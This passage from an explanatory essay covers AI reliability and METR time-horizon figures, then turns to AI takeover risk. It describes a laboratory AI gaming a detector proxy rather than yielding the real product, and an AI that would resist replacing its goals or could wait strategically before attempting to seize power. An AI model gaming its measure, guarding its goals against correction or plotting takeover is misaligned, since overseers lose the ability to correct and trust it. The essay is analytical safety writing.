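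The nine-second figure is unreliable because the calculation extends the curve far beyond the range where the data constrain it, and a few badly specified tasks that no model can pass would be enough to distort it. GPT-5's figures give 94% at the same four and a half minutes, although Opus 4.6 is clearly the stronger model. The calculation is useful only as a warning that a 50% horizon measured in hours implies very little about the length of task a model can do with near-perfect reliability.

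It is also unclear whether the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is growing. The 50% horizon was about 5.5 times the 80% horizon for GPT-5 and about 14 times for Opus 4.6. But a commenter under the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* observed that the two horizons had historically moved together. The uncertainty around each figure is wide, and the two models were tested on different sets of tasks, which can affect the results considerably. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR updated its tasks, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

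The organisation now also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models it has tested since then have reached that limit.

The formula also clarifies the argument that harder tasks always remain. The chance of success depends only on t/h, the length of the task relative to the model's horizon. If the horizon doubles and people give the model tasks twice as long, it will fail as often as before, even though it has become more reliable at every task it used to do. Users could therefore see a steady rate of failure through years of progress. But that rate depends on which tasks people choose, and if they kept to tasks of the old length, failures would become rarer.

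Reliability matters more for long projects, in which errors accumulate. Suppose a project has a thousand steps, and any uncorrected error ruins it. An AI that gets 99.9% of steps right will finish only 37% of such projects. If it also catches and repairs nine errors in ten, it will finish 90% of them. How well an AI corrects itself can matter more than how rarely it errs, provided its checks aren't prone to the same errors they are supposed to find.

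### Whether thinking and simulation can replace failure

One reply to the argument from failure is that a superintelligence could rehearse in simulation. A simulation may consist of millions of identical parts that all obey the same few rules, so a small amount of data could be enough to fit it, whereas a model that treats every observation separately needs a lot. An AI could use simulated atoms to build a model of molecules that needs less computation, use that model to build one of cells, and continue up to people and societies. On this view, mistakes would almost disappear above some level of intelligence. The idea's proponent makes an exception for even smarter superintelligences, since simulating one would amount to building it.

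A simulation based on the laws of physics improves on the simulator that would have copied catalyst B's success rate from a mistaken report, because its results could contradict the report. In the laboratory, that might lead the AI to test B before anybody had lost a run. But small errors matter a lot in chemistry. At room temperature, an error of 5.7 kilojoules per mole in the energy needed to start a reaction changes the predicted rate tenfold, and each further level of modelling adds its own approximations. An AI would have to check its simulations against experiments to know when to trust them. Simulations would probably greatly reduce the number of failures it needs, though they would probably help least where its knowledge of the rules is mistaken.

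The data people have recorded may also support far more conclusions than people have drawn from it. It could already be enough to work out how to do many things that nobody has tried, so an AI might succeed at some of them the first time, without any new evidence.

Another reply is that an AI doesn't have to be reliable to succeed. It might think about a problem for the equivalent of a thousand years, then try a hundred plans at once and need only one of them to work. If each plan independently has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 99.4%. Shared errors limit this strategy, as they limit voting. If all hundred plans rest on the same false belief, they will all fail.

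The simplest reply is that people make mistakes too. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained a serious gap, but errors like that make no difference to humanity's dominance over chimpanzees. The outcome of a conflict depends on the relative ability of the two sides, and an AI could make many mistakes that people could neither foresee nor exploit. This seems decisive against the argument that people will stay in control because an AI is fallible, but it doesn't show that the AI's mistakes would be harmless.

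### What mistakes mean for safety

An AI's mistakes might give people a chance to intervene. A commenter under Hua's post expects the first AIs that try to take power to be poorly calibrated, and their overconfidence to lead them into plans that fail partway through, with disastrous results for the AIs themselves. The commenter therefore expects more warnings of this kind than traditional stories of AI takeover suggest.

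A failed attempt could warn people, but the warning would help only if they noticed it, understood it and changed course, and if the attempt was not itself a catastrophe. An AI that knew how likely it was to fail might also wait. People might then take each year without an attempt as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, and give AI systems more access to their money and accounts.

Most people who expect a superintelligence to keep failing at the edge of its abilities do not find this reassuring. They think it would be powerful enough to defeat humanity on purpose, and that it might also destroy humanity by accident while attempting physics that no human understands. Making its goals safe would not be enough, because a system with no wish to harm anyone could still cause such an accident. An AI that recognised this risk might refuse some of the things people asked of it.

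Which of these effects dominates depends partly on whether people can predict the AI's errors. People can guard against a predictable error or, in a conflict, exploit it, as the Go amateurs exploited KataGo's mistakes about rings. An efficient AI would make no predictable errors, but it could still be unreliable because it could make errors that nobody foresaw. Developers may move AI systems in this direction unintentionally. They have strong reasons to fix the failures they find, so the remaining failures will tend to be ones that neither they nor the AI thought to look for.

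Overconfidence also matters before AI becomes extremely capable. Another commenter in Hua's thread agreed with JG that an AI able to take over could probably handle its own overconfidence, but pointed out that weaker AIs will shape the situation it arrives in. If people rely on an overconfident AI to check whether the next one is safe, its mistake could still have effects after it has been replaced.

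### Correcting beliefs does not correct goals

Even if an AI did learn to remove nearly all of its factual errors, it would not necessarily remove its bad goals. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI will fix what *it* regards as flaws. An AI able to change itself probably would, since greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, but it would use its current goals to decide which changes were improvements.

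In the earlier example, the laboratory AI's goal was to make the detector report successes, but the chemists wanted the real product. This version adds a third catalyst, C, whose by-product the detector counts as a success. The table gives the number of successes per hundred runs.

| Catalyst | Successes the detector reports | Runs that yield the real product |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 80 |
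| C | 95 | 20 |

If the AI wrongly believes that A is the best of the three, learning the truth raises its score, by its own measure, from 60 to 95, so it has a strong reason to correct the belief. But it has a reason not to adopt the chemists' goal. If it did, it would use B, and the detector would report 80 successes per hundred runs instead of 95, which is worse by the goal it has now. Correcting the AI's beliefs has made things worse for the chemists, because an AI that still believed A was best would have given them 60 runs with the real product instead of 20.

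More generally, let U be the AI's present goal, expressed as a number for each outcome, and U′ a possible replacement. An AI with goal U would choose the action a that maximises the expected value of U, and one with goal U′ would choose some action a′ that maximises the expected value of U′. By the definition of a maximum,

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] \ge \mathbb{E}[U \mid a'],$$

so by its present standard the AI never expects to gain from the replacement through the actions it would then take. There can be exceptions when something else responds to the goal itself, for example if the chemists would switch off an AI that kept the old one. No such inequality protects a false belief. The AI expects true beliefs to serve its goal better, whatever the goal is.

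If Anyone Builds It argues that an AI would not necessarily become kinder as it grew wiser. Some people do, but no law makes this true of all minds. A serial killer who became more intelligent and disciplined would probably just become more dangerous. When a person torn between spite and harmony chooses harmony, they already had a preference for harmony that could be strengthened. An AI may have different conflicting drives, and it would settle the conflict using other drives of its own. If it doesn't care about human welfare, it probably doesn't care about becoming an AI that does.

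An AI that reflects on itself could even undo some of its makers' success. If they gave it something like human curiosity, it might decide that calculating how useful each piece of information is would work better, and remove the curiosity. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that deceiving an AI into reforming itself looks no more promising. Its makers could let it believe that it was already working towards a wonderful future and hope that it rebuilt itself to match. But an AI able to rebuild its goals that thoroughly could probably also detect the deception.

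The argument does not show that an AI's goals will be bad, since an AI that started with good goals would have the same reason to keep them. It also applies most clearly to an AI with a single, settled goal, which real systems may not have. In another short post, Hua suggests that language models are beginning to show preferences that work somewhat like values, and that a model might reflect on them until they formed a consistent system. For example, it might replace separate rules against stealing and cheating with one general rule against harming people, and that rule could have unintended consequences. He doesn't consider this a real problem in current models, but thinks researchers could start to measure it.

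An AI whose goal is to do what the chemists want could still learn from them that it had misunderstood what they want. But its makers would have to give it that goal, because it couldn't acquire the goal from experiments on catalysts, however many it ran.
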